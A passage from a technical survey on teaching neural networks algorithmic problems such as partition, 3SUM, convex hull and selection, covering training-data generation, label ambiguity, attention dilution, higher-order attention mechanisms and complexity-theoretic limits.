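A transformer trained on a million polynomial systems of this kind solved nearly all new systems from the same generator. The harder test used systems generated forwards, where a program drew polynomial systems at random and kept those a conventional solver could solve. The network found a Lyapunov function for 73 percent of these. It scored only 35 percent on a second forward set, where the task was to find a barrier function, a weaker version of a Lyapunov function that may also be zero away from the resting point. A system counted as solved if any of the network's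 50 guesses passed an external check.

Alfarano and colleagues then added 300 solved barrier examples to the million training systems, 0.03 percent of the total. Accuracy rose from 35 to 89 percent on the barrier set and from 73 to 83 percent on the Lyapunov set. Adding just 30 barrier examples raised accuracy on the barrier set to 61 percent, while adding 10,000 forward Lyapunov examples raised it only to 38 percent. The network had probably already learned much of what it needed, and the few barrier examples adapted it to the kinds of systems and answers in the test.

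The researchers argue that a network that had only learned to reverse the generator would have scored close to zero on the forward sets. This seems right, but those sets contain only systems of two or three equations that the conventional solver could handle. The researchers also tested random systems of that size whether or not the solver could handle them, removing only those that a simple test showed to be unstable. The network trained with the 300 extra examples found Lyapunov functions for 11.8 percent of these systems, compared with 1.1 percent for the conventional method. A network trained only on 300,000 solver-labelled barrier examples reached 11.7 percent, so backward generation added almost nothing there. It helped more on systems with up to five equations, where the network with the extra examples scored 10.1 percent and the one trained only on solver-labelled examples scored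 8.0 percent.

### Rewriting solved instances

One way to run a solver less often is to label a few instances, called seeds, and turn each into many variants with the same answer. Shuffling a list doesn't change the answer to 3SUM or partition, and neither does multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant. Rotating a set of points leaves the same ones on the convex hull. Making variants takes almost no computation, but the data set still contains only as many independent problems as there are seeds. All the variants of a seed should go into the same set, whether training or test, because otherwise the test set will contain near-copies of training instances.

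Some rewrites preserve only one label. Adding a number to a 3SUM list preserves a "yes", and removing one preserves a "no". If a generator used both, longer lists would more often be "yes", and a network could use length to predict the label. Some satisfiability generators instead use a solver to find pairs of formulas that differ in one literal but have opposite labels. If a program perturbs an input after computing its label, the label can become wrong.

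*It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* (Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster, 2020) applied rewriting to conjunctive query containment, an NP-hard problem about databases. The task is to decide, for two queries $p$ and $q$, whether every result of $p$ is also a result of $q$, whatever the database contains. For example, if $p$ asks for all rows of a table and $q$ asks for only the rows whose first two entries are equal, then $q$ is contained in $p$ but not vice versa.

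A query is more constrained if it has more conditions per variable. To balance the seeds, the researchers found by experiment how constrained the two queries had to be, relative to each other, for containment to hold about half the time. They drew the yes and no pairs by the same process, so simple features of the text were unlikely to reveal the label. A program then rewrote the labelled pairs without changing their labels. If $p$ was contained in $q$, it could narrow $p$ by adding a condition or merging two variables, or widen $q$ by deleting a condition or splitting a variable in two. If $p$ was not contained in $q$, it could widen $p$ by splitting a variable, or narrow $q$ by adding a condition or merging variables.

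These rewrites can undo the balance of the seeds. In the yes pairs, $p$ tends to gain conditions and $q$ to lose them, while in the no pairs, $q$ gains conditions. Comparing the number of conditions in the two queries therefore helps predict the label.

### Why a fast generator must leave instances out

Choosing the rewrites more carefully might remove that bias. But Yehuda and colleagues also proved that, under a common assumption, no fast generator can cover every instance of an NP-hard problem and label each one correctly.

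A sampler is a generator that takes a size $n$ and a string $r$ of random bits, and returns an instance $x$ with its correct yes-or-no label. It is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, and complete if every instance of every size has a nonzero chance of appearing. A theorem rules out an efficient complete sampler for any NP-hard problem unless NP = coNP, which would mean that every "no" in every NP problem has short evidence, just as every "yes" does. Most complexity theorists believe that NP and coNP are different.

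The proof uses the sampler's random bits, $r$, as evidence for the label. With $r$ fixed, the sampler always gives the same output.

1. Take any instance $x$ whose answer is yes. Since the sampler is complete and always correct, some string $r$ makes it output $x$ with the label yes.
2. Anyone who has $r$ can check the answer by running the sampler on it and seeing whether $x$ comes out with the label yes. This takes polynomial time, and $r$ cannot be too long, because the sampler has no time to read more than a polynomial number of bits.
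3. If the true answer for $x$ is no, the check fails for every $r$, because the sampler never outputs a wrong label. So $r$ is valid evidence for a yes, and the problem is in NP.
4. The same argument with yes and no exchanged shows that the problem is in coNP.

Finding $r$ for a given instance may be extremely hard, but membership in NP only requires that $r$ exists. For a planted partition list, $r$ determines the planted split, which is the usual evidence that a perfect split exists. For a list with no perfect split, $r$ would have to serve as a short proof that none exists, and nobody knows how to give such proofs in general.

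If the problem is also NP-hard, correct answers to its instances are enough to solve any problem in NP in polynomial time. If each answer comes with the random bits that prove it, anyone can repeat the whole computation and confirm the result, including when the result is no. Every "no" instance of every NP problem would then have a short proof, so NP would equal coNP.

If NP ≠ coNP, a fast generator that never mislabels an instance of an NP-hard problem must never produce some of the problem's instances. The theorem doesn't establish how many are missing or whether they matter.

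Yehuda and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which nearly everything a sampler can produce is trivial. They start from a set of strings $L_1$ that efficient programs almost never generate, which they construct using a program that picks at random from a slowly growing list of all possible programs and runs its choice for slightly longer than polynomial time. Every efficient sampler eventually appears on the list, so if this program hardly ever outputs a string, neither does the sampler. They then put an extra bit in front of every string and make the label match this bit whenever the rest of the string is outside $L_1$. A network trained on samples could score almost 100 percent by outputting the first bit, without learning anything about $L_1$.

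However, the supplement by Yehuda and colleagues doesn't prove that $L_1$ is NP-hard, which is supposed to be the source of the example's difficulty. It proves only that samplers rarely hit $L_1$. There is also some reason to doubt that $L_1$ is NP-hard. People usually prove NP-hardness by giving a fast translation from satisfiability formulas to instances of the problem with the same answers. With such a translation, a program could write formulas with planted solutions and reliably turn them into members of $L_1$, which would conflict with the sampling result, at least if the translated strings keep getting longer. The main theorem doesn't depend on this example.

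### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem doesn't apply to selection, 3SUM, convex hull, or partition with small numbers, because fast exact algorithms can label all of their instances. When the numbers in partition are larger, a solver can still label short lists exactly, because the theorem only restricts generators that run in polynomial time. A study that trains and tests on lists of 20 numbers can therefore have complete and correct data.

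The theorem also requires every label to be right. A generator could draw 20 ten-bit numbers with an even total and always label the list yes. It would be fast, cover every such list and almost never be wrong, because these lists have about 160 perfect partitions on average. But the proof fails if the generator makes even rare mistakes, because $r$ no longer proves anything. Such a generator is still of little use, because its mistakes are concentrated on the unusual lists that a network would most need in training.

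A problem can also be hard even when its answers have short evidence. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a 0 or a 1 using a published key, so a generator can produce any number of encrypted bits, each labelled with the original. A network that learned to predict these labels would break the encryption, and cryptographers believe that no efficient program can do this for a good scheme. The abstract of *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach* states that a fast generator samples from "an easier sub-problem", but that sub-problem can still be too hard for any network to learn.

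A further complication arises when the sampler isn't complete. Let $A$ be the set of instances it can output with the label yes, and $B$ the set it can output with the label no. By the argument above, membership of either set has short evidence. A network trained on these samples only has to tell $A$ from $B$, and may answer anything on instances in neither. Complexity theorists call this a promise problem. *On Promise Problems* (2005) credits Even, Selman and Yacobi with introducing the notion in 1984. According to the *Survey of Disjoint NP-Pairs*, the fundamental question about two such sets is whether an efficient algorithm can separate them.

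Placing the sampled task in NP ∩ coNP is therefore a little loose, because problems in those classes have a definite answer for every instance. A more careful claim is that if NP ≠ coNP, at least one rule that fits all the samples is not NP-hard in the strict sense, which requires a fast translation from every NP problem. One rule that fits every sample answers no exactly when the sampler could have output the instance with the label no. Every "no" under this rule has short evidence, so the rule defines a problem in coNP. If every NP problem had a fast translation into this one, every "no" in NP would have short evidence too, and NP would equal coNP.

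In the broader sense of NP-hardness, a program may use the rule many times and combine the answers. The argument isn't sufficient here, because a coNP problem can be NP-hard in that sense. In *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography*, Even, Selman and Yacobi refuted one conjecture about such questions and proposed another. In current terms, the new conjecture is that every pair like $A$ and $B$ has some separating rule that is not NP-hard even in the broader sense. The 2020 theorem doesn't prove this.

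The theorem doesn't apply to methods that don't use labels. For example, a network that proposes a split of a list can be scored on the difference between the two sums, without anyone knowing the smallest possible difference. But complexity theory also limits these methods. *Optimizing Solution-Samplers for Combinatorial Problems* (2023) states that, under standard assumptions, a model that generates solutions to hard combinatorial problems cannot be efficient both to optimize and to sample from.

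Alfarano and colleagues cite the 2020 paper as a warning that backward generation can concentrate on easy sub-problems, which is why their tests on forward-generated systems matter. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025), by contrast, examines how a learner may have an easier task when it only has to succeed on data from efficient samplers. It also discusses the conjecture that there are sets whose members are easy to recognise but that efficient samplers can hardly reach, and shows that proving this conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP.

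*Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction* (2026) describes a more practical response, which is to build satisfiability formulas with guaranteed labels and no solver. The method generated data orders of magnitude faster than labelling with a solver, and graph networks trained on the data performed better. It matches the structure of the test benchmark rather than trying to cover all formulas, and the paper leaves extending it to the hidden community structure of specialized industrial formulas for future work. This is a reasonable response to the theorem if someone knows in advance which formulas they need to solve, but success on the matched benchmark isn't evidence of a general algorithm.

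### What the label contains

For partition, the label is a yes or no in the decision version and a number in the value version. In the search version, the label can be a mask that marks the numbers in one of the two groups, such as 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 for the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4. The mask is also a witness, a solution that anyone can check by adding up the groups. A network that outputs only a yes or a number provides no evidence for its answer.

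A poor network can look accurate when the labels are numbers. For lists of twenty 30-bit numbers, the approximation used earlier gives the smallest difference a mean and standard deviation of about 6,600 each. A network that predicted 6,600 for every list would typically be wrong by thousands, but that error would be less than a millionth of the list's total of around ten billion. Evaluations should therefore compare the network's error with that of the best constant prediction, not with the size of the inputs.

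Masks have a similar problem. Fifty points drawn uniformly from a square have about ten hull corners on average, so a network that marks no points labels about 80 percent of the points correctly, even though its exact-match score is zero.

For 3SUM, a mask could mark every number that belongs to some match, or just the three numbers of a single match. The first version has only one correct answer, but the network has to find all the matches. In the second, the network only has to find one match, but there may be many correct answers, which also makes training harder.

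### When several answers are correct

Every partition has at least two correct masks, because either group can be the one marked with ones. If the generator picks that group at random, each number is labeled 1 half the time. A network that outputs a separate probability for each number then minimizes the loss by outputting 0.5 for all of them.

Nandwani, Jindal and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Learning of One-of-Many Solutions for Combinatorial Problems in Structured Output Spaces*, give the smallest example of this. Suppose that (0, 1) and (1, 0) are both correct, and that training uses both as targets. If the network gives probability $p$ to a 1 in the first position, the loss for that position is

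$$-\log p - \log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.5$. The same holds for the second position. If the network then picks each digit independently, it outputs (0, 0) or (1, 1) half the time, and neither is correct. More training only brings it closer to this result.

For partition, always labeling the group that contains the first number with ones removes some of the ambiguity, but a list of 20 ten-bit numbers still has about 160 perfect partitions. The generator could always choose the one that comes first in some fixed order. This would make the labels consistent, but finding that particular partition may be harder than finding any perfect one.

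Nandwani and colleagues changed the training instead. They used Sudoku puzzles, half of which had several solutions, and gave the network at most five solutions for each. In the simplest of their improved methods, the loss compares the network's output only with the listed solution closest to it. This can lock in an unlucky early choice, so another method has a second network pick the target. The second network is trained with rewards, but these only measure how well the main network's output agrees with the listed solutions. Any valid solution counted as correct in the test. The average scores over three runs, in percent, were:

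| Training target | Puzzles with one solution | Puzzles with several |
|---|---|---|
| All listed solutions | 87.9 | 9.1 |
| One solution, picked at random and then fixed | 87.5 | 13.7 |
| Puzzles with one solution only | 89.2 | 66.4 |
| Listed solution closest to the output | 88.3 | 76.9 |
| Solution picked by a second network | 88.7 | 81.7 |

Removing puzzles with several solutions from the training data raised accuracy on such puzzles from 9.1 to 66.4 percent, even though the removed labels were all correct. Picking one solution per puzzle at random and keeping it fixed was hardly better than using them all, because similar puzzles could still have very different targets.

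Ordinary solvers can cause the same trouble when they return one of several equally good solutions. *Learning Hard Optimization Problems* (2021) treats the resulting variation as noise that hides the relationship between instances and answers, and proposes a way to generate labels with less of this variation.

Nandwani and colleagues point out that problems with many solutions are easy for a traditional solver, but their networks became less accurate as the number of solutions grew. This complicates the choice of density for problems like partition. Long lists of small numbers have many perfect splits, which makes them easy for a search algorithm but may make their masks poor training targets. The yes-or-no label and the smallest difference are unique, so they don't have this problem.

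### When the order of the output is arbitrary

Even a unique solution can have many correct descriptions. The convex hull of a set of points is a single polygon, but a list of its corners can start at any corner and go in either direction. In *Pointer Networks*, Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly always listed the corners counter-clockwise, starting from the one that came earliest in the input. They call this choice arbitrary but helpful because it makes the training targets less ambiguous.

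The network was designed for answers that are positions in the input. One recurrent network reads the points and stores a vector for each. A second produces the answer one corner at a time. At each step, it scores every stored vector, turns the scores into probabilities, and selects a point. Because it computes one score per input point, the same network can handle any number of points. An ordinary recurrent network with a fixed set of possible outputs needs separate training for each size.

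The network trained on a million examples, each containing between 5 and 50 points. A predicted hull counted as correct only if the whole polygon was right, regardless of which corner the list started from.

| Points in the test | Correct hulls (%) | Area of the true hull covered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 87.0 | 99.8 |
| 50 | 69.6 | 99.9 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| 200 | 22.1 | 99.9 |
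| 500 | 1.3 | 99.2 |

On sets of 50 points, a plain recurrent network trained only on sets of that size got 1.9 percent of convex hulls right, and one with attention over the input got 38.9 percent. The pointer network did clearly better. It still got half of the hulls right on sets of 100 points, twice the largest size it was trained on, but it failed on nearly all sets of 500 points, so it had not learned a general algorithm.

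The area scores barely reflect this failure because the missing pieces are thin slivers, so a polygon can miss several corners and still cover nearly all of the hull. The larger number of corners doesn't explain the failure either. Random sets of 50 and 500 points have about 10 and 16 corners on average, so if errors at different corners were independent, the network would be getting about 96 percent of corners right at 50 points and only about 77 percent at 500. Vinyals and colleagues found that most mistakes involved points lying nearly on a line, which also cause trouble for conventional hull programs.

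The effect of output order is even stronger in sorting. *Order Matters* (Vinyals, Bengio and Kudlur, 2015) describes a network that returns each number's position together with its rank. These pairs give the full answer in any order, so a list of five numbers has 120 correct outputs. If the training targets use a new random order each time, even a perfectly trained network has to spread its probability evenly over all 120. With random orders, the networks never matched the accuracy they reached with a fixed order, even on five numbers. For tours and for dividing a set of points into triangles, fixing the order improved accuracy by at least five percentage points. Even with a fixed order, the best sorting scores, which came from different versions of the network, fell from 94 percent for lists of five numbers to 57 percent for ten and 10 percent for fifteen.

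Vinyals, Bengio and Kudlur also used the network to search for a good order during training. When they always chose the order with the highest current probability under the network, it got stuck on an arbitrary one, much as the Sudoku networks could get stuck on the closest solution. To avoid this, they trained on all orders equally for the first 1,000 steps, then drew orders at random in proportion to their current probability. They tested this on five-word sequences, not on an algorithmic problem. The network settled on the natural order of the words or something close to it, such as the reverse, and did as well as one trained on the natural order from the start.

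Ordering the input can also help, but it may carry out part of the algorithm in advance. Sorting the points by angle beforehand raised accuracy on the convex hull problem by up to ten percentage points. Sorting is most of the computation in Graham's scan, so a network trained on sorted points has a much simpler procedure to learn from the same labels.

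## Choosing a network that can represent the procedure

A network can learn a procedure only if some setting of its weights can carry it out, so it helps to consider before training what the network could compute with weights set by hand. Even if a suitable setting exists, gradient descent may not find it. A general algorithm also requires a single setting that works for inputs of every length, whereas several of the positive results below give a separate network for each length.

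### Selection and diluted attention

The obvious way for a transformer to select a number is to give it a higher score than the others and copy it. An attention head computes a score $s_j$ for each element of the list and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n}}.$$

Softmax attention outputs a weighted average of the elements' vectors, with weights computed from their scores. Suppose the right number scores 5 points more than the others, which all have the same score. Its weight is $e^5/(e^5 + n - 1)$, which is about 0.95 in a list of 8, 0.70 in a list of 64 and 0.13 in a list of 1,024. In the longest list the right number still has the highest score, but the other numbers together get 87 percent of the weight.

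Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that this dilution eventually affects every head that attends to the whole input, provided the inputs come from a finite vocabulary. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most $\delta$, no weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$. A finite vocabulary gives a bounded set of input vectors, and every layer keeps them bounded. Feed-forward layers are continuous, so they map a bounded region to another bounded region, and attention only takes averages, which stay within the same bounds. There is therefore a limit on $\delta$ in every layer that doesn't depend on $n$, so all the weights shrink towards zero as $n$ grows.

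How soon this matters depends on $\delta$, the difference between a head's highest and lowest scores. When the researchers ran Gemma 2B, a small Google language model, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens (pieces of text), $\delta$ averaged 5.7 across heads and reached 14.8 in one. At that length, a head with a $\delta$ of 5.7 can put at most 7 percent of its weight on one token, while a head with a $\delta$ of 14.8 can put over 99 percent on one.

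The gap can grow slowly and still prevent dilution. Keeping 95 percent of the weight on one element requires a gap of $\ln(19(n-1))$, which is about 4.9 for 8 elements, 9.9 for 1,024 and 16.8 for a million. Some earlier designs get this growth by multiplying all scores by $\log n$. This works as long as the right element's score stays clearly above the next-highest score, but the two are usually closer in a longer list drawn from the same range.

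Veličković and colleagues tried a different remedy, which adjusts the temperature, a number that divides all the scores before the exponential. A lower temperature magnifies the gaps. They trained a network with one attention head to report a property of the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. Then, without retraining, they lowered the temperature whenever the weights were spread out. The accuracies, in percent, were:

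| Items in the set | Ordinary softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6 | 98.6 |
| 64 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| 256 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| 1,024 | 53.8 | 57.7 |
| 4,096 | 22.6 | 24.9 |
| 16,384 | 12.4 | 14.0 |

The gains are small, and Veličković and colleagues call the method ad hoc. A temperature of zero would put all the weight on the highest-scoring item, but in large sets that is sometimes the wrong item, and the right one would then get no weight. Training with zero temperature from the start also tends to work badly in large transformers, because a small change in the network's parameters usually doesn't change which item is chosen, which leaves gradient descent without a useful gradient. The researchers list other options, such as weights that need not sum to one, but note that these make it harder to rank items.

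Dilution prevents a network from selecting a number by concentrating attention on it, but the network can instead select by computing shares of the list. If the numbers lie between 0 and 255, a head can give every element equal weight and represent each number by a vector with a single 1 in one of 256 places. The average of these vectors gives the share of the list that each value makes up. The feed-forward network at each element can then add up the share of smaller numbers and compare it with $k/n$. This method uses completely diluted attention and one setting of the weights. As lists grow, it fails only when the arithmetic can no longer resolve a share of $1/n$. It would also fail under a value shift, because the vectors have no place for the number 256.

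Attention also has an advantage over other designs when a task involves looking things up. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, studied a task in which each element lists $q$ positions and the network must return the average of the data stored there. One attention unit can do this with a width that grows with $q$ but only logarithmically with the length of the list. A recurrent network's memory and a feed-forward network's first layer must both grow at least in proportion to the length.

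### Matching pairs and matching triples

An attention score depends on two elements at a time. That is enough to find pairs of numbers that add up to a multiple of $M$. Sanford and colleagues constructed an attention unit of width 3 that does this by placing each number $x$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi x/M$ and computing the score

$$s_{ij} = c\cos\frac{2\pi(x_i + x_j)}{M}.$$

A head can compute this score because the cosine of a sum splits into products with one factor from each number. The score reaches its maximum $c$ exactly when the two numbers match. With $M = 10$, the pair 3 and 7 scores $c$, while 3 and 6 scores $0.81c$. If $c$ is large enough, nearly all the attention weight goes to matches. When there is no match, a blank element that always scores $c$ absorbs the attention weight, so the feed-forward network that follows can distinguish the two cases. Because of dilution, $c$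 must grow with the length of the list, so each length has its own network weights.

The corresponding task for 3SUM is to mark every number that belongs to a triple adding up to a multiple of $M$. Sanford and colleagues proved that a single layer of standard attention must be very large to do this on long lists. If $M$ is larger than the list length $N$, and the layer has $H$ heads of width $m$ and computes with $p$ bits of precision, then $Hmp$ must grow at least as fast as $N/\log\log N$, which is almost proportional to $N$.

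The proof uses a puzzle about communication. Alice and Bob each hold some of the same $n$ possible items and want to know whether they have one in common. Any method that is always right and uses no randomness requires them to exchange at least $n$ bits in the worst case. They can turn the question into a list that starts with 0. For each item $i$, numbered from 2, Alice adds the number $i$ if she holds it and 1 if she doesn't. Bob adds $M - i$ if he holds it and 1 if he doesn't. The 0 then belongs to a matching triple exactly when they share an item. For example, take $M = 10$ and items 2, 3 and 4. If Alice holds 2 and 4 and Bob holds 3 and 4, the list is 0, 2, 1, 4, 1, 7, 6, and the triple is 0 + 4 + 6. (The three positions must be different here. The paper's own definition allows repeats, in which case 0 + 0 + 0 would always match.)

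Suppose a one-layer transformer could mark the matching numbers. Its output for the 0 depends on the rest of the list only through each head's weighted average, which is one sum over the list divided by another. Alice can compute her share of both sums and send it to Bob, who adds his own share and finishes the calculation. The messages take about $Hmp$ bits, ignoring the small $\log\log N$ factor. If $Hmp$ were much smaller than $n$, this method would use fewer bits than any method can.

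The obstacle is how much information about the rest of the list can reach one position in a single step. The amount of arithmetic is not a problem, since a layer that scores every pair does about as much work as the two-ended sweep. The information limit matters only for long lists. A single attention head of width 128 with 16-bit numbers can pass on 2,048 bits, but a list of 16 numbers below 64 contains only 96 bits, so a failure on lists that short needs a different explanation.

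*Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* shows that even infinite precision doesn't let a small single layer do triple matching, although one number with enough digits could encode the whole list. The proof cuts the list in two and treats the second half as parameters that determine how the network responds to the first. There are about $n/2$ first halves for which some second half produces each possible pattern of yes and no answers. A formula with few parameters and few arithmetic operations cannot produce that many patterns, even if its numbers have infinitely many digits. So the number of heads, the width or the size of the final feed-forward network must grow as some power of $n$. In other respects this bound is weaker than the one from Sanford and colleagues. It doesn't specify the power, and a large feed-forward network would satisfy it, whereas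 their bound holds for feed-forward networks of any size.

For more than one layer, there is only a conjecture, by Sanford and colleagues, that the product of heads, width, precision and number of layers must still grow as some power of $N$. They argue informally from the case of one matching triple hidden in a long random list. Each position can take in a limited number of other elements per layer, so in a small network, probably no position ever receives two of the three numbers. This isn't a proof, because a network might combine partial information about many numbers instead of collecting a few complete ones. The communication proof can't settle the question either, because it uses only the output for the initial 0, which two layers of constant width can compute by finding a matching pair among the other numbers and reporting it. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026)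 still describes lower bounds for several layers as a challenging direction, and its own bounds concern running time.

The task is easier if two of the three numbers always stand next to each other, because a two-layer transformer of width 3 can then add neighbours in the first layer and match pairs in the second. Extra positions in the input could also hold intermediate results, which Pfau, Merrill and Bowman tested in their 3SUM experiment.

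### Attention over triples

A more direct solution is to let each position score every pair of other elements. Sanford and colleagues showed that a single unit of this three-way attention, with width 5, can mark all matching triples. Its score is $c\cos(2\pi(x_i + x_j + x_k)/M)$, which splits into four terms, each the product of three factors, one from each number. However, this method needs $n^3$ scores, about a billion for a list of 1,024 elements.

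The *Strassen Attention* paper proposes a cheaper version, whose score adds up three pairwise products:

$$s_{ijk} = f_i\cdot g_j + g_j\cdot h_k + h_k\cdot f_i.$$

Here $f$, $g$ and $h$ are vectors computed from single elements. Pairwise products are enough for 3SUM because $(a+b+c)^2$ contains only squares and the products $ab$, $bc$ and $ca$. A head can therefore compute $-(x_i + x_j + x_k - M)^2$, which is largest when the sum is closest to $M$, and a second head can do the same for $2M$. The exponential of the score is a product of three factors, each depending on two elements, so a program can compute the layer by multiplying matrices. In theory this takes well under $n^3$ steps, but the methods used in practice take about $n^{2.8}$ or $n^3$.

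To test this, the researchers trained one-layer networks on the balanced lists of 30 to 35 numbers described earlier. Three-way attention and Strassen attention reached high accuracy, and standard attention did significantly worse. But these scores are hard to interpret because of how they built the data. Their generator drew at most 5,000 lists and reordered them at random to get 50,000. According to the paper, they then trained on a random 90 percent of the data and used the other 10 percent for both validation and testing. If the split came after the reordering, as this suggests, roughly 99 percent of the test lists have a reordered copy in the training set. Reordering doesn't change which numbers match, so a network could do well by memorizing the original lists.

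It is also unclear whether the theorem explains the weak result for standard attention. The networks had a width of 128 and there were only 37 possible values, so a standard head could compute each value's share of the list. A large enough feed-forward network could then work out which numbers have a match. The experiment may show which networks are easier to train on this task, but it doesn't show that standard attention of this size cannot represent the solution.

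Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman (2026), in *Poly-Attention*, generalized these mechanisms to scores that combine any fixed number of elements. If a score uses only pairwise products, the elements can be drawn as points and the products as lines between them. When the lines form no closed loop, a program can compute the layer in about $n^2$ steps, as for standard attention, by summing over the outermost elements first and passing the totals inward. With a chain of three elements, for example, a layer can look up the city where a person lives and then the country that contains it. In an experiment with sequences of 51 elements, one such layer learned this kind of two-step lookup, while one layer of standard attention did not. Two standard layers also learned it but needed more passes through the data.

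For 3SUM, the squared sum involves all three pairs, which form a loop. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that two heads of some mechanism in their family can find solutions to any fixed polynomial equation, including 3SUM, but this result doesn't give a quadratic-time layer for 3SUM. They also argue that mechanisms outside the loop-free group need more than quadratic time. Their argument for full three-way attention relies on the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. The 3-SAT algorithms of 2026 refuted an assumption about satisfiability that this hypothesis implies, so the argument no longer supports that lower bound. The lower bound for Strassen attention relies on a separate conjecture about the Max-2SAT problem.

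There is also some evidence from language models. In *Fast and Simplex*, Roy, Chou and colleagues (2025) used three-way attention in every fourth layer and restricted each token to a window of 512 by 32 others to limit computation. In a model with 3.5 billion active parameters (weights used for each token), the loss on four tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge was between 0.5 and 2.3 percent lower than with standard attention. With 1 billion active parameters there was no gain. The windowed version cannot compare triples spread across a long list in one layer, so these results are weak evidence about 3SUM. Roy and colleagues also overstate a conjecture by Sanford and colleagues about polynomial growth, writing that it showed standard transformers need exponentially many layers for triple matching.

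Three-way attention suits 3SUM because every solution consists of three numbers. Partition and subset sum call for a different kind of network because their solutions can contain any number of elements, and scoring all groups of $t$ elements takes about $n^t$ steps.

### Max-plus attention for partition and knapsack

The textbook methods for these problems are dynamic programs, which build up an answer in a table, one item at a time. Knapsack is a typical example. Each item has a weight and a value, and the goal is to pack the most valuable selection that stays within a weight limit. Let $B(w)$ be the highest value found so far for a total weight of $w$. A new item with weight $a$ and value $b$ changes the table to

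$$B(w) \leftarrow \max\big(B(w),\; B(w-a) + b\big).$$

This uses only maximum and addition. The table of reachable sums for partition has the same form, with 0 for a reachable sum, $-\infty$ for an unreachable one, and $b = 0$.

Softmax attention can only approximate a maximum. Hashemi and colleagues replaced it with max-plus attention, which performs these two operations directly. The layer first takes the logarithm of its positive inputs, sets the others to $-\infty$, and subtracts a learned constant. It then computes three vectors for each element: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It does this with matrix products in which addition replaces multiplication and maximum replaces addition. The score between two elements is

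$$s_{ij} = -\Big(\max_t\,(q_{it} - k_{jt}) - \min_t\,(q_{it} - k_{jt})\Big),$$

where $t$ runs over the coordinates. It is zero if the query and the key differ by the same amount in every coordinate, and negative otherwise. For the query (3, 1, 0), the key (5, 3, 2) scores 0 and the key (5, 1, 0) scores −2. Finally, the head takes a maximum over the list in each coordinate,

$$y_i = \max_j\,(s_{ij} + v_j),$$

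and an exponential converts the result back to ordinary numbers.

Each output coordinate comes from a single element, so lengthening the list does not dilute it. A longer list can still cause errors, because an added element may have a higher sum of score and value than the correct one.

Hashemi and colleagues also proved that max-plus attention can run dynamic programs. Their theorem starts with a graph of $N$ states, whose connections have a direction and a weight $w_{uv}$ and form no cycles. The program starts with $d_v(0) = 0$ for one state and $-\infty$ for the others, then repeats the step

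$$d_v(t+1) = \max_u\,\big(w_{uv} + d_u(t)\big).$$

For any number of steps $T$, there is a network with $T$ layers and $N$ heads per layer whose values after layer $t$ are exactly the $d_v(t)$. A head's output has the same form as this step, with scores in place of connection weights and value vectors in place of the current table, so each layer can carry out one step for all $N$ states.

$N$ is the number of states in the program, which can be much larger than the number of items in the list. For partition with eight numbers no larger than 10, a state consists of a sum from 0 to 80 and the number of items considered so far, so there are 729 states and 8 steps. For twenty 30-bit numbers, there are typically over 200 billion states. A network with max-plus attention still has to compute the whole table of states.

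The theorem also assumes that the graph is given, but in partition and knapsack the graph's connections depend on the instance. For example, a 3 in the list links the sum 5 to the sum 8, and a 4 links it to 9. As stated, the theorem provides a network for each graph, but solving partition would require one set of weights that works for every graph. The number of layers must also grow with the number of steps. The theorem therefore doesn't imply the good accuracy that Hashemi and colleagues report on some longer lists, which is an experimental finding.

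### What complexity theory rules out

Partition is NP-hard, but an ordinary feed-forward network can solve it exactly for eight numbers of any size. There are 128 ways to split the list, and for each split the difference $D$ between the two sums is a weighted sum of the inputs with weights of 1 and −1. Its absolute value is $\max(D, 0) + \max(-D, 0)$, so 256 units can compute all 128 absolute differences. Seven rounds of pairwise comparisons then find the smallest, using $\min(a, b) = a - \max(a - b, 0)$. The same design is practical for 20 numbers, where it needs about a million units, but not for 60, where it needs more than $10^{18}$.

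NP-hardness limits how slowly the network's size can grow. Suppose that for every $n$ some network answered all satisfiability instances of length $n$ correctly, and that its number of weights and their precision grew only polynomially with $n$. A polynomial-size digital circuit can carry out such a network's arithmetic, so satisfiability would be in P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when each input length may have its own circuit. Every other problem in NP would also be in P/poly, because satisfiability is NP-hard. Most theorists think P/poly does not contain all of NP, partly because this would make an infinite hierarchy of complexity classes above NP collapse to its second level.

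The argument applies however the weights are found, so more data, longer training or a separate network for each input length would not get around it. But it concerns only how network size grows across all input lengths. It sets no minimum size for a network that handles formulas with 20 variables, or even 1,000, and it doesn't rule out small networks that are wrong on rare instances.

Transformers that answer without writing intermediate steps have a tighter limit. With a fixed number of layers and a precision that grows at most logarithmically with the input's length, they can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth, using gates that check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on. Such circuits can add, multiply and divide in a fixed number of stages, and a transformer layer requires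 only these operations. TC⁰ lies inside P, and theorists believe it is smaller, because some problems in P seem to need long chains of dependent steps.

Selection, 3SUM and convex hull don't need such chains. For selection, a circuit can count in parallel how many numbers are smaller than each element. For 3SUM, it can test all triples at once. In convex hull, a point is a corner unless it lies in a triangle or on a line segment formed by other points, and a circuit can test all these triangles and segments at once.

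More surprisingly, the same is true of subset sum when the numbers are small, although the table of reachable sums looks sequential. For the list 3, 5, 12, 14, consider the product

$$(1+z^3)(1+z^5)(1+z^{12})(1+z^{14}).$$

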